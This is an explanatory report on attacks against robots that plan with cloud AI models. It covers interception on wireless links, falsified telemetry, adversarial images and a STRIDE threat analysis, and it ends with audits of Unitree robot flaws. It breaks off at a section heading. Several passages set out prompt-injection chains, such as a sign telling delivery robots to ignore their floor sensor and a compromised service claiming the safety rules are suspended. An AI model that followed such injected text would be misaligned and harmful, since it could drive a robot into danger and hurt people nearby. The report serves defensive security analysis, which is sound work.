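# Wireless interception and sensor-data attacks on robots that rely on cloud AI

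## Robots that send their sensor data to a cloud model

Many mobile robots run only part of their software on board. They send telemetry (camera images, range readings, position, battery state and reports on their last action) to a computer elsewhere. An AI model there plans what to do next and sends the plan back for the robot to carry out. The model has no other information about the robot's surroundings, so an attacker who alters the telemetry in transit can change the plan without tampering with the robot or the model.

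Robots that send their sensor data to a remote model mostly use two kinds. A vision-language model takes images and text and outputs text, while a vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Either can run on a server in the same building as the robot or in the cloud, on a provider's machines reached over the internet.

### Why the model runs elsewhere

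Robot builders were moving computation off the robot before they began using language models. *FogROS2* (2022) describes an extension to ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, that runs demanding tasks on rented cloud machines. The extension cut grasp planning time from 14 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

Large models can need more memory and speed than a robot's onboard computer has. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured what a robot needs to drive around and handle objects. Mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation together take about 50 GB of memory, but a common onboard computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, has 32 GB. The Orin is also slower than a data-centre GPU. In one task, a pair of robot arms had to hand over a tape and put it in a box. The model took about 60 milliseconds to produce each new batch of movements on the GPU and 440 on the Orin. With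 the Orin, the arms ran out of movements while they waited for the next batch, and they jerked. They succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 80% with the GPU.

A more powerful onboard computer also shortens battery life. The Stretch 3, a $25,000 mobile robot with one arm, has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses 30 watts for its motors and sensors. On those figures, it would run for six hours with a 6-watt board that only forwards data, but only 2.4 hours with a 60-watt computer instead.

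Robots don't always need a remote model. The larger Jetson Thor did the tape task as well as the data-centre machine, but with a shorter battery life. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models as fairly small, at 1 to 5 billion parameters, but still favours running them on a shared server on the factory floor. Over Wi-Fi 7, the server answered up to about three times faster than the Thor, including network delay. For models of this size, the case for a remote server rests on cost, weight and speed, and better onboard chips could weaken it.

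When a model answers in text, its distance from the robot adds little to the wait. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, streamed video from a Unitree G1 humanoid to an 11-billion-parameter model running either on a nearby server or in the cloud. An answer took 1,600 milliseconds from the nearby server and 1,685 from the cloud. Generating the text took over 85% of the time on the nearby server.

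A robot cannot wait for a reply from the cloud to avoid a chair leg, so fast reactions stay on board. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model whose main part runs in the cloud and answers in under 160 milliseconds. A small decoder on the robot turns its output into movements, for a total delay of about 250 milliseconds. In *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a cloud model supplied waypoints about three times a second while the robot used its own laser scanner to avoid obstacles. In *Physical AI* (2026), three functions stay on robots that handle objects even when the reasoning is remote: checking each action, controlling the motors, and responding when a reply never arrives.

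Because of this split, the robot acts on old information, which matters for security. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that a cloud reply describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. By the time the reply arrives, the robot has moved. At half a metre per second, it travels about 12 centimetres during a delay of 250 milliseconds, and about 84 centimetres during the 1,685 milliseconds that Ahmad and colleagues measured. In designs like the one Zheng, Cao and colleagues study in *AceVLN* (2026), the robot keeps driving on its last guidance until new guidance arrives. Old information is normal in such a system, so an attacker who makes it a little older may not be noticed.

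### One control cycle

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes the parts of a robot that plans with a cloud model, and its scheme is useful for following one decision from start to finish. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot might have to bring a parcel to an office across a landing, with a staircase going down straight ahead.

1. The robot's camera takes a picture. A range sensor that points at the floor ahead gives 0.4 metres on level ground and 1.6 metres where the stairs drop away.
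2. The robot transmits the picture and the reading, with its position, battery state and the outcome of its last movement, to an edge server: a nearby computer that gathers telemetry, builds requests to the cloud model and passes commands back.
3. Software on the edge server turns the data into a description of the scene: a landing, stairs going down ahead, an open corridor to the left.
4. A prompt builder joins this description to the delivery task, notes from earlier cycles and the operator's safety rules.
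5. The edge server sends the finished prompt to the cloud model, which replies with a plan: turn left and follow the corridor.
6. A program called the orchestrator matches the plan against the skills the robot has and sends it a command.
7. The robot's controller converts the command into wheel speeds. The sensors then register the new surroundings, and the cycle starts again.

Only the first stage involves the staircase itself. Every later stage works from telemetry or from text that software generated from it. The command's wording also reveals little about the danger. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) notes that "move forward" may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff, so a filter that looks for dangerous language would find nothing to flag.

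Real systems shorten or rearrange the cycle. A vision-language model can take the picture directly, so it doesn't need a separate description. A vision-language-action model outputs movements, so there is no plan in words to translate. The example also assumes that the floor reading goes only to the edge server. A robot with a drop sensor wired straight to its motor controller would stop at the top step regardless of the model's output.

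### The robot-edge link and the edge-cloud link

The robot-edge link is the wireless connection between the robot and its edge server. The robot uses it to send telemetry and receive commands, and anyone in radio range can at least receive its signals. Pohland and colleagues needed about 100 megabits per second to send lossless video from three cameras. Compressing the video reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, but the robot arms then failed more often.

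The edge-cloud link runs over the internet from the edge server to the model provider. Far less data crosses it, but the data is more revealing because a single prompt combines the task, the scene, the session history and the safety rules. A robot without an edge server connects directly to the cloud model, so its edge-cloud link begins at its own Wi-Fi radio.

The protocols on these links work at different levels, so one message may use several at once. For example, an MQTT message can travel inside a TLS connection over Wi-Fi.

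| Protocol | Usual place | What it does | Protection it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | Robot-edge link | Carries data by radio to an access point | With a password, encrypts the radio hop and nothing beyond it |
| Bluetooth | Robot to a phone or hand controller | Short-range set-up and manual control | Depends on how the two devices paired |
| DDS | Robot-edge link, beneath ROS 2 | Lets programs publish and read named data streams | Optional security features, which ROS 2 leaves off by default |
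| MQTT | Robot to edge server or to the maker's cloud | Passes messages between devices through a central server, the broker | No encryption of its own; operators can run it inside TLS |
| TLS | Edge-cloud link, and around other protocols | Encrypts a connection and lets a device check, by certificate, whom it is talking to | Secrecy, detection of changes and proof of the server's identity |

Ahmad and colleagues sent their humanoid's video over WebRTC, a system with built-in encryption that browsers use for video calls. The audits of actual products cover how commercial robots set these protocols up and where their makers went wrong.

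### What an attacker on the path needs

In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone on the path between two parties reads, changes, drops or replays their messages while each party mistakes the attacker for the other. The attacker might get onto the path by joining the same Wi-Fi network, setting up a false access point that the robot joins in error, or corrupting an address lookup so that the edge server's traffic goes to the wrong machine. Nagaraja and colleagues cover the false access point and the corrupted lookup in their analysis of every point where data crosses from one zone of trust into another.

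An attacker on the path between a robot and its cloud server can read the traffic only if encryption or identity checking fails. A missing identity check is less obvious than missing encryption because the traffic may look well protected. Encryption shuts out everyone except the two ends of a connection, but without an identity check, the attacker can be one of those ends. The attacker then holds one encrypted connection to the robot and another to the server, and can read the unencrypted messages in between.

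TLS closes this gap with certificates. When a connection opens, the two sides exchange data that lets both compute the same secret keys. The server then sends a certificate, in which an authority the device trusts confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name. The server also signs the exchange with the matching private key. An attacker can copy the certificate but cannot produce the signature. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, requires that data stay secret and changes be detected even when an attacker has "complete control of the network".

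TLS protects the connection from interception only if the robot checks that the server's certificate is genuine and carries the right name. The standard leaves the interpretation of certificates to the people who design and build applications on top of TLS, so a robot can use TLS and still be open to interception because it accepts any certificate. TLS also makes proof of the client's identity optional. A server that doesn't require it needs another way to distinguish the real robot from an attacker who connects and submits fake telemetry.

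### What correctly checked TLS leaves open

Even if the delivery robot uses TLS correctly, an attacker on the path can still see when messages pass and how long they are, though the attacker can't read the robot's floor reading or alter it unnoticed. TLS does not hide message length unless the two ends add padding. In *Can You Still See Me?* (2022), researchers recorded the TLS traffic between a remotely operated robot and its controller and trained a neural network to recognise the robot's movements, with an average accuracy of around 60%. They also report perfect accuracy on links with packet loss and delay, but it is strange that a worse network would make recognition easier, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) studied the same question for a robot arm that picked up an object, poured water, turned on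 a switch or pressed a key, using methods from research on guessing which website a person is visiting. Both studies examined traffic between a robot and its controller, and traffic to a cloud model may have a different pattern.

An attacker on the network path can also delay the whole stream of messages or cut it, although TLS numbers its records, so an attacker can't remove one from the middle of a connection undetected. Yang and colleagues simulated bad networks rather than attacks, but their results give some idea of the effect. They dropped 15% of messages, delayed 10% by between half a second and 1.5 seconds, and added outages of one to two seconds. A robot that followed the cloud model's waypoints exactly as they arrived completed 16.7% of its runs. With onboard software that corrected each waypoint for the distance travelled since and steered around obstacles, it completed 76.7%.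 But without that software, the robot completed only 20.0% even on a good network with a steady delay of 200 milliseconds, so most of its failures came from ordinary delay and moving obstacles, and the bad network added few.

TLS protects data only while it travels between two endpoints. The edge server has to decrypt the telemetry to use it, so an intruder on that machine can change the floor reading before it enters the prompt. Encryption also doesn't help when the data was misleading from the start. If someone hangs a deceptive sign on the landing, the camera records it and TLS delivers the image intact.

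### Three ways to corrupt the model's input

The staircase shows how differently false input can work. In each case below, the attacker wants the robot to drive straight on.

State poisoning feeds the model false sensor values that contain no instructions. The attacker changes the floor reading from 1.6 metres to 0.4, perhaps along with a matching position. The model reasons correctly from the false reading and concludes that, because the floor is level and the office is ahead, the shortest route is straight on. Since 0.4 metres is the sensor's usual reading, an operator who checks the log afterwards sees nothing odd unless the camera image contradicts it. That contradiction is the attack's weak point, but experiments are needed to determine how much weight a model gives it.

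An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Here the attacker alters many pixels of the camera image very slightly, so that a person still sees stairs while the vision software reports a carpeted floor. The change exploits the way a particular model processes images rather than conveying a message, so the attacker needs that model, a similar one to practise on, or many chances to try. This report explains the mathematics alongside the experiments on altered images.

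Prompt injection places text in the model's input so that the model follows that text instead of its operator's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text as a user and indirect when the text arrives as data. An indirect injection on the landing could be a sign printed with an instruction for delivery robots to disregard their floor sensor and continue ahead. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that this works because software turns the picture into a description and puts it in the same prompt as the operator's rules, where part of the scene can then act as an instruction. The sign requires no network access. An attacker on an unprotected link could insert the same words into a status message or draw them into an image.

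State poisoning and prompt injection can look similar. A false status field that reads "level floor ahead" is state poisoning, because it makes a claim about the world without telling the model what to do. "Ignore the floor sensor" is prompt injection, because it is an instruction. A filter that searches for instructions may stop the injection, but it is not designed to catch the false status.

### Attacks on the reply

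An attacker can also tamper with the responses sent back to the robot instead of its telemetry. On the edge-cloud link, the attacker can replace the model's safe plan with another. On the robot-edge link, they can alter a command or replay an old one. For example, "forward two metres" may have been correct in the corridor a minute ago but would now send the robot down the stairs. These attacks don't require fooling a model, and they let the attacker choose the robot's movement, whereas corrupted input only makes a movement more likely.

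An attacker who falsifies sensor data can cause an unsafe command without forging it. If the floor reading is false, the cloud model still produces the plan and the orchestrator still issues the command, and both can arrive unaltered over properly authenticated connections. Signing every command would expose forgeries but would not stop this attack, because the unsafe command would carry a valid signature. To catch it, the robot has to compare the command with data that did not come through the same telemetry, such as a reading from a drop sensor under its own front wheels.

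## A threat analysis of one robot's wireless link

The delivery robot's control cycle follows a scheme from a threat analysis that Nagaraja and colleagues published in April 2026. They traced how data moves between one ground robot, an edge server, and a cloud language model, and listed what an attacker could do wherever data enters or leaves a protected area, including at the link between the robot and the edge server.

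### Drawing the system and its boundaries

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for ways to misuse it, ideally before anyone builds it. Nagaraja and colleagues start from a data flow diagram, in which boxes stand for programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows stand for the data moving between them. Their diagram has five programs on the edge server and treats the whole robot as a sixth. The edge server's three data stores hold a session memory, a library of the robot's skills, and a collection of prompts and safety rules. The outside parties are the operator, the cloud model, the physical surroundings, a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, and an external service that supplies information such as maps or weather.

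A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, requests that cross one often need authentication, and the data may need checking or blocking. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. The cloud model stays outside both, and they assume that its plans may be unsafe even when nobody has attacked it. They examine six crossings:

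1. **Operator and edge server.** Tasks go in and status reports come out.
2. **Edge server and cloud model.** Prompts go out and plans come back.
3. **Fixed camera and edge server.** Video comes in from a device outside the system's control.
4. **External services.** Information reaches the edge server directly, or reaches the cloud model when it consults a service while working on a plan.
5. **Edge server and robot.** Commands go out over the wireless link, and action status and telemetry come back.
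6. **Robot and surroundings.** The robot moves, and its sensors observe the result.

### The STRIDE checklist

Nagaraja and colleagues applied STRIDE at each crossing. STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, paired each threat with the security property it violates. The examples in the last column come from the robot-edge link.

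| Threat | Meaning | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | Authentication | A false access point poses as the edge server |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An attacker rewrites a sensor reading in transit |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | Non-repudiation | After a collision, no reliable record shows what caused the command |
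| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper learns the robot's position, route and battery state |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unavailable | Availability | Jamming cuts the robot off from the edge server |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | A flaw in the robot's wireless software lets an attacker take over its computer |

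All six threats can apply to a program in the diagram, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data in motion. Spoofing applies to the two ends of a link, so the analysis has to cover the robot and the orchestrator as well as the messages between them.

Analysts can apply STRIDE to each box and arrow in a system diagram separately, or to each interaction between two parts. Nagaraja and colleagues worked by interaction because assumptions about trust change where parts interact. Experiments give little reason to prefer either variant. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Teams that worked by interaction did somewhat better, whereas those in the original experiment did somewhat worse. Neither study found a significant difference in speed or precision.

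STRIDE also predates language models, and Shostack's *PHANTOM B Whitepaper* warns that it may not always cover the threats specific to them. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore drew on three public catalogues of attacks, covering computer networks, machine-learning models and language-model applications. They sort the threats into matching groups, as two of the researchers had done earlier in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*. The groups are conventional network attacks, attacks on perception such as adversarial perturbations, and attacks through language, chiefly prompt injection.

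### Commands to the robot

An attacker can block commands on an unprotected robot-edge link as well as alter or replay them. Jamming drowns out the radio signal, while a deauthentication attack forges the message that tells a Wi-Fi device to disconnect. Either attack stops commands, telemetry and acknowledgements at once. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a robot without a fail-safe may then continue its last action indefinitely.

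The effect of losing contact depends on the form of the command. A command to move forward two metres ends by itself, but a robot told to move forward at half a metre per second would travel five metres during a ten-second loss of contact unless its onboard software stopped it.

Unsafe commands can also come from the orchestrator, even when no attacker is on the wireless link. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the orchestrator passes on the model's plans without checking whether speeds and waypoints are within safe limits or whether a requested skill belongs to the current task.

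### False action status

After each command, the robot reports how the action went. Nagaraja and colleagues don't specify a protocol for these reports, but ROS 2 has a standard form for them. As Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) describe it, one program sends another a goal, receives feedback while the action runs, and asks for a result at the end. Here the edge server would send the goal, and the robot would return the feedback and result.

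Suppose the cloud model plans two commands for the delivery robot, a left turn and then a four-metre drive along the corridor. The turn fails because a wheel catches on a doormat. The robot reports the failure, but an attacker changes the result to "succeeded". The orchestrator then sends "forward four metres" to a robot that still faces the stairs. Both commands were correct and arrived unaltered. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a false report of success hides a failed attempt to avoid an obstacle.

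Changing a reported success into a failure can also do harm. The orchestrator may repeat a turn the robot has already made, leaving it facing the wrong way. A run of false failures could keep the orchestrator requesting new plans. Nagaraja and colleagues list endless replanning, triggered by crafted error conditions, as a way to stall the robot and use up the operator's paid access to the cloud model.

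The attacker has to alter the right message, though. ROS 2 also broadcasts each goal's status, but Biggs and colleagues explain that this broadcast is for inspection tools and that the program waiting for the result doesn't use it. False values in this broadcast would mislead someone watching a monitoring screen but wouldn't change the next command.

### False telemetry

Action status goes to the orchestrator, while sensor telemetry goes to the vision software that writes the scene description for the prompt. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how an attacker could corrupt this telemetry on the link by fabricating sensor readings or by adding adversarial perturbations that make the vision software misclassify objects. Either method can give the cloud model a false description of the scene.

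An attacker can cause many of the same errors without touching the network. Nagaraja and colleagues list false GPS signals, laser pulses that create ghost obstacles in a range scan, and sound at a frequency that disturbs the robot's motion sensor. Each attack needs equipment suited to the sensor and a way to reach it. On an unprotected link, an attacker could write the false position, obstacle or rotation directly into the message.

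An attacker can learn from telemetry without changing anything. Position, battery state and a series of waypoints reveal where the robot is going and how far it has got, which would help someone choose when to interfere.

### Three kinds of attack on one link

Nagaraja and colleagues' main finding is that their three groups of threats occur at the same crossings, and their example is the robot-edge link. A man-in-the-middle attack can change the messages on this link, and a telemetry image sent over it can contain an adversarial perturbation or show a sign with a written instruction.

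The fixed camera's video feed is open to the same three kinds of attack as the robot-edge link, so the overlap seems to come from sending sensor data to a language model, whether or not the data travels by radio. Not every attack begins on the link. In the analysis, the visual prompt injection starts with text in front of the robot's camera, and the link only carries the picture.

ROS 2 has optional features that authenticate programs, encrypt their messages and detect changes in transit. According to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), these features protect a message only once it enters the communication system and do not establish that its contents match the robot's physical state. They would stop an outsider from changing the floor reading on the link but, like TLS, would not detect a deceptive sign.

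One attacker can also combine the methods, as later experiments on hidden instructions do.

### Three chains from entry to movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three complete attack paths, because a list of threats at separate crossings doesn't show whether an attacker could get from one of them to a moving robot.

A malicious operator, or someone using a stolen account, types an instruction on the operator's screen that is designed to override the safety rules. The prompt builder combines it with the scene description and the rules, the cloud model returns an unsafe plan, and the orchestrator turns that plan into commands. The attack works only if the attacker can enter the instruction, the model follows it, and no effective check stops the plan before the robot moves. The design weakness is that no program between the operator's screen and the robot independently judges whether a plan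 is safe. Safety therefore depends on the model's training to refuse, which the instruction is written to defeat.

An attacker can place a message in the fixed camera's view, as with the sign on the landing, and the scene description carries it to the cloud model. Nagaraja and colleagues call this weakness cross-modal translation, in which visual content becomes text that can redirect the whole plan. In an older vision system, the damage might end at a mislabelled object. The attack depends on the description including the sign's words, since "a sign on the wall" would omit the message.

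While the cloud model works on a plan, it consults an external service that the attacker has compromised. An entry there claims that a new site policy has suspended the obstacle-avoidance rules, and the model uses this claim in its plan. The weakness is that the edge server can neither see nor check the model's exchange with the service, so it has no record that the model consulted anything.

The evidence is stronger for one of the three attack chains than for the other two. For the chain involving the operator's instruction, Nagaraja and colleagues cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two sets of attacks that made robots take harmful physical actions. For the other two, they cite attacks on image-reading models and on applications built with language models. These attacks make the injection step credible, but they don't test whether the injection would affect a robot's movement.

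Any of the three could outlast the original intrusion if the edge server saves the hostile text in its session memory and the prompt builder adds it to later prompts.

### A chain that starts on the wireless link

None of these chains begins with an attacker altering telemetry on the wireless link, but Nagaraja and colleagues list that threat, and their diagram contains every data flow it would need. The following chain uses those flows to construct such an attack on the delivery robot at the top of the stairs. It does not appear in their paper.

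1. The range sensor measures 1.6 metres to the floor ahead. The robot sends this reading to the edge server with a camera image of the stairs.
2. An attacker on the robot-edge link changes the reading to 0.4 metres and replaces the image with one recorded earlier in a level corridor.
3. The vision software describes a level floor and a clear path.
4. The prompt builder adds this description to the delivery task and the safety rules, one of which forbids driving towards a drop.
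5. The cloud model applies the rule, finds no drop in the description, and plans to go straight on.
6. The orchestrator finds "move forward" in the skill library and sends the command, with an ordinary speed and distance, back over the link.
7. The robot drives over the top step.

The attacker acts only in step 2, so TLS on the edge-cloud link would not prevent the attack. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the opening steps, in which fabricated readings corrupt the scene description. The path from prompt to movement is the same as in their other chains.

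Several things could interrupt the attack. Authentication on the robot-edge link would expose the change in step 2. An unaltered camera image would contradict the false range reading, though the model might not give the image enough weight. A drop sensor wired to the motors would stop the robot at step 7. Whether step 5 succeeds is an empirical question, which later experiments test by intercepting a vacuum robot's exchange with ChatGPT and by passing false range readings to a language model.

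Adding the safety check missing from the operator chain would not be enough here. A second program that compared the plan with the safety rules and the scene description would approve it, because the description does not mention the drop. A speed limit would not stop the plan either. In Nagaraja and colleagues' design, the fixed camera could provide independent evidence if it had a view of the landing, since its video reaches the edge server by a separate route. The attacker would then have to falsify both feeds consistently.

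### Missing logs

After the fall, an investigator would need to know whether the operator, the model, a faulty sensor or someone on the network caused it. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that the investigator could not determine this from their system. They find that repudiation is possible at every crossing because no program keeps a tamper-evident log, a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The cloud provider also supplies no cryptographic proof of which reply its model generated, and the fixed camera doesn't sign its frames.

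One way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries, so that each includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such records for data that passes between the parts of a software agent. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) adapts a different method to robots that run ROS. The logging system uses up a long secret key as it authenticates new entries, and a separate machine keeps a copy of the key to check them later. An intruder with full control of the robot can still change the log, but the check will reveal the change.

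Such records need not slow a robot down much. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and keeps tamper-evident records of them. Their agents were programs that call tools and query databases, so the figure is only a guide for robots. Still, it is much shorter than the second or more that a cloud model can take to answer.

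The choice of what to log matters as much as the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs as well as its actions. For an attack on the wireless link, that is not enough if only the edge server keeps a log, because the server would record the false 0.4 metres it received. A log on the robot would show 1.6 metres for the same moment, and the mismatch would show that the reading changed somewhere between the two. If someone had spoofed the sensor itself, both logs would show the same false reading.

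### Limits of the analysis

Nagaraja and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave tests on a physical robot to future work. The missing safety checks and logs are gaps in the general design they diagrammed, and makers of robots on sale may have added either.

The list of threats is probably also incomplete. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. On average, the teams overlooked 64% to 69% of the threats, and 19% to 24% of those they reported were wrong. Experienced analysts may do much better, but Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker would catch.

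STRIDE lists threats, but estimating their risk is a separate step. Nagaraja and colleagues note that priorities depend on the type of robot. A drone's wireless link has a longer range than a ground robot's, which exposes it to more attackers, but the drone is harder to tamper with by hand. Running the language model on the robot would remove the network threats to its prompts but put a heavier load on a small computer.

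The analysis is also narrow, covering only one robot. It excludes attacks on the model's training data, as well as attackers who begin with privileged access, such as a dishonest administrator of the edge server. An outsider may still gain such access during an attack, for example by sending a crafted image that exploits a flaw in the server's image-decoding software.

The most important assumption about the wireless link is that a nearby attacker can read, insert and change traffic. Whether that is true of a particular robot depends on how its maker has secured the connection.

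## How exposed the links of commercial robots are

Security researchers who examined commercial robots found some links that a nearby attacker could read and alter, and others whose encryption would prevent this. They also found many robots that an attacker could take over without intercepting anything. None of the researchers tested how a cloud model responds to false sensor data from such a robot.

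### Four weaknesses in the Unitree G1

Ahmad and colleagues used the Unitree G1 humanoid to stream video to a remote model. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, copied its files, and watched its programs and network connections as it ran. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) combines those results with a Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre had found independently.

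Mayoral-Vilches worked from inside his own robot and withheld how he first got in. His audit is therefore better evidence of what an intruder on the robot can see than of what an eavesdropper on the network can. Four of the weaknesses affect the robot's links, and each requires a different position:

| Weakness | Position an attacker needs | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted DDS messages between the robot's programs | On the same local network as the robot | Reading sensor data; later research showed that outsiders can also send messages |
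| MQTT reports to outside servers | On the robot itself, because TLS protects the reports in transit | Reading; altering is plausible but untested |
| Chatbot and media connections that accept any certificate | On the path between the robot and the server | Reading and altering, in principle |
| Weak encryption of configuration files | In possession of the robot's files | Removing one of two layers of encryption |

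The DDS messages are the easiest to reach. Mayoral-Vilches counted more than 40 data streams on the G1, including microphone audio, camera video, laser scans and the robot's estimate of its movement. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that anyone on the same network segment could collect this data just by listening. The robot also runs a version of ROS 2 that lost support in May 2023. DDS carries sensor data before any program prepares it for a remote server, so an attacker who could insert a false laser scan there would not need to break the encryption on a later link.

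The MQTT connections, which use TLS 1.3, are better protected. The G1 connects to Unitree's servers within five seconds of starting, then sends a report every five minutes on its battery, its orientation, the position and temperature of its joints, and the programs it is running. Mayoral-Vilches read these reports with a probe on the robot that copied each message just before encryption, so he did not show that someone listening on the Wi-Fi could read them.

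The G1 robot proves its identity to the MQTT broker with a private key, which it keeps in a file that any program on the robot can read or overwrite. Someone who copied the key might be able to log in as a G1 and submit false reports. The broker refused an anonymous login. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to try logging in with the copied key for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

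How much data the G1 sends is also unclear. Mayoral-Vilches recorded 187,378 bytes going to the main server in ten minutes, which is about 2.5 kilobits per second, but he gives the rate as 1.03 megabits per second, about 400 times higher. If the byte count is right, the connection carried far too little data for video. He calls the G1 a surveillance platform in his report, but in the joint paper the researchers acknowledge that they established only the upload of the status report and could not confirm that audio, video or maps left the robot.

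The third weakness matters most for attacks on cloud AI, because it affects the G1's chatbot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the chatbot program, which keeps a connection open to a remote server, accepts any certificate, as does the program that streams audio and video. Someone on the network path between the robot and the server could therefore read and change the chatbot's conversations.

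The evidence for this is limited, though. For the chatbot, Mayoral-Vilches shows one line of code that turns off the certificate check. His only reported test connection to the server used an address without TLS, and the server dropped it. Neither paper describes an intercepted session or shows a reply from the chatbot server making the robot move.

The configuration files matter less to an outsider, who would first need to copy them from a robot. Unitree encrypts them twice. The outer layer uses the same key on every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it in under 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depends on the individual robot's hardware, and more than 500 attempts to break it failed. A computer could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible starting values, but the researchers did not complete that search, so they did not show that an attacker could rewrite the files, for example to point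 the robot at a different server.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. His report concludes that only AI security agents can defend against attacks by other AI agents, and Alias makes such an agent. This is a reason to trust his measurements more than his warnings. The report also contradicts itself in Unitree's favour when it says the G1 has no hard-coded secrets, because he had found a key shared by every unit. It calls the robot's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. The joint paper states that Unitree received the findings before publication, but includes no reply from the company.

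### Taking over Unitree robots from nearby

An attacker who controls the robot can change a camera image or range reading before the robot encrypts it. Several flaws in Unitree's robots gave a nearby attacker this control.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface that owners of Unitree robots use to enter Wi-Fi details. The robots all protected this interface with the same key, and they could run text in the Wi-Fi name or password as a command. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. Anyone in Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could pass the attack on to others nearby.

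Two more flaws affected the Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the first, which Laflamme and another researcher found two days after their robot arrived. The Go2 accepted DDS messages from any sender on its network, and one type of message could make it run a program with full privileges. This goes further than the G1 audit, which showed only that DDS traffic was readable.

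The DDS flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 on the EDU models that Unitree sells for research and teaching. The attack failed on the ordinary 1.1.11 firmware because Unitree had hidden the DDS streams. Laflamme expects the EDU models to stay vulnerable because of what they have to offer their users. This is a particular problem for cloud AI because researchers who connect a robot to their own AI model are likely to be using an EDU robot.

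The second Go2 flaw lets an attacker run code on the robot by altering the preset actions in the phone app's database. It affects the same range of versions, including the ordinary 1.1.11. Unitree released version 1.1.13 in February 2026 to fix it and began vetting scripts that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme describes the company's security team as stretched but prompt and professional.

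He then spent about three months on the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two separate attacks that resulted. One uses the chatbot program, which accepted uploaded files without properly checking their names, so an attacker could plant and run a file with five DDS messages and no login. According to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026), the attacker needs a cable connection or access to the robot's own Wi-Fi network.

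The other attack starts over Bluetooth and has four stages:

1. A nearby device asks the G1 for an encrypted copy of the robot's secret key. The robot supplies it without pairing.
2. Unitree's cloud service decrypts the key for any logged-in customer, without checking who owns the robot.
3. With the key, the attacker changes the robot's Wi-Fi settings and makes it join a hotspot they control.
4. A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program gives the attacker full control.

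In the third stage, the attacker becomes a man in the middle, because all the robot's internet traffic over Wi-Fi now passes through their hotspot. TLS would still protect that traffic if certificates were checked properly. But if the chatbot program accepts any certificate, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported a year earlier, the attacker could alter its traffic without taking over the robot. According to Paganini, Laflamme went straight on to full control, so combining the hotspot with the certificate flaw remains untested.

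VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026 and paid Laflamme at least $5,000. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no Unitree guidance confirmed a fixed firmware version for either flaw. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this.

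Attackers can also exploit software updates. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how an outsider can alter firmware for the Go2 and other Unitree models so that the robot still accepts it as genuine. Encrypting the updates doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can obtain the key material.

### Links that allow interception

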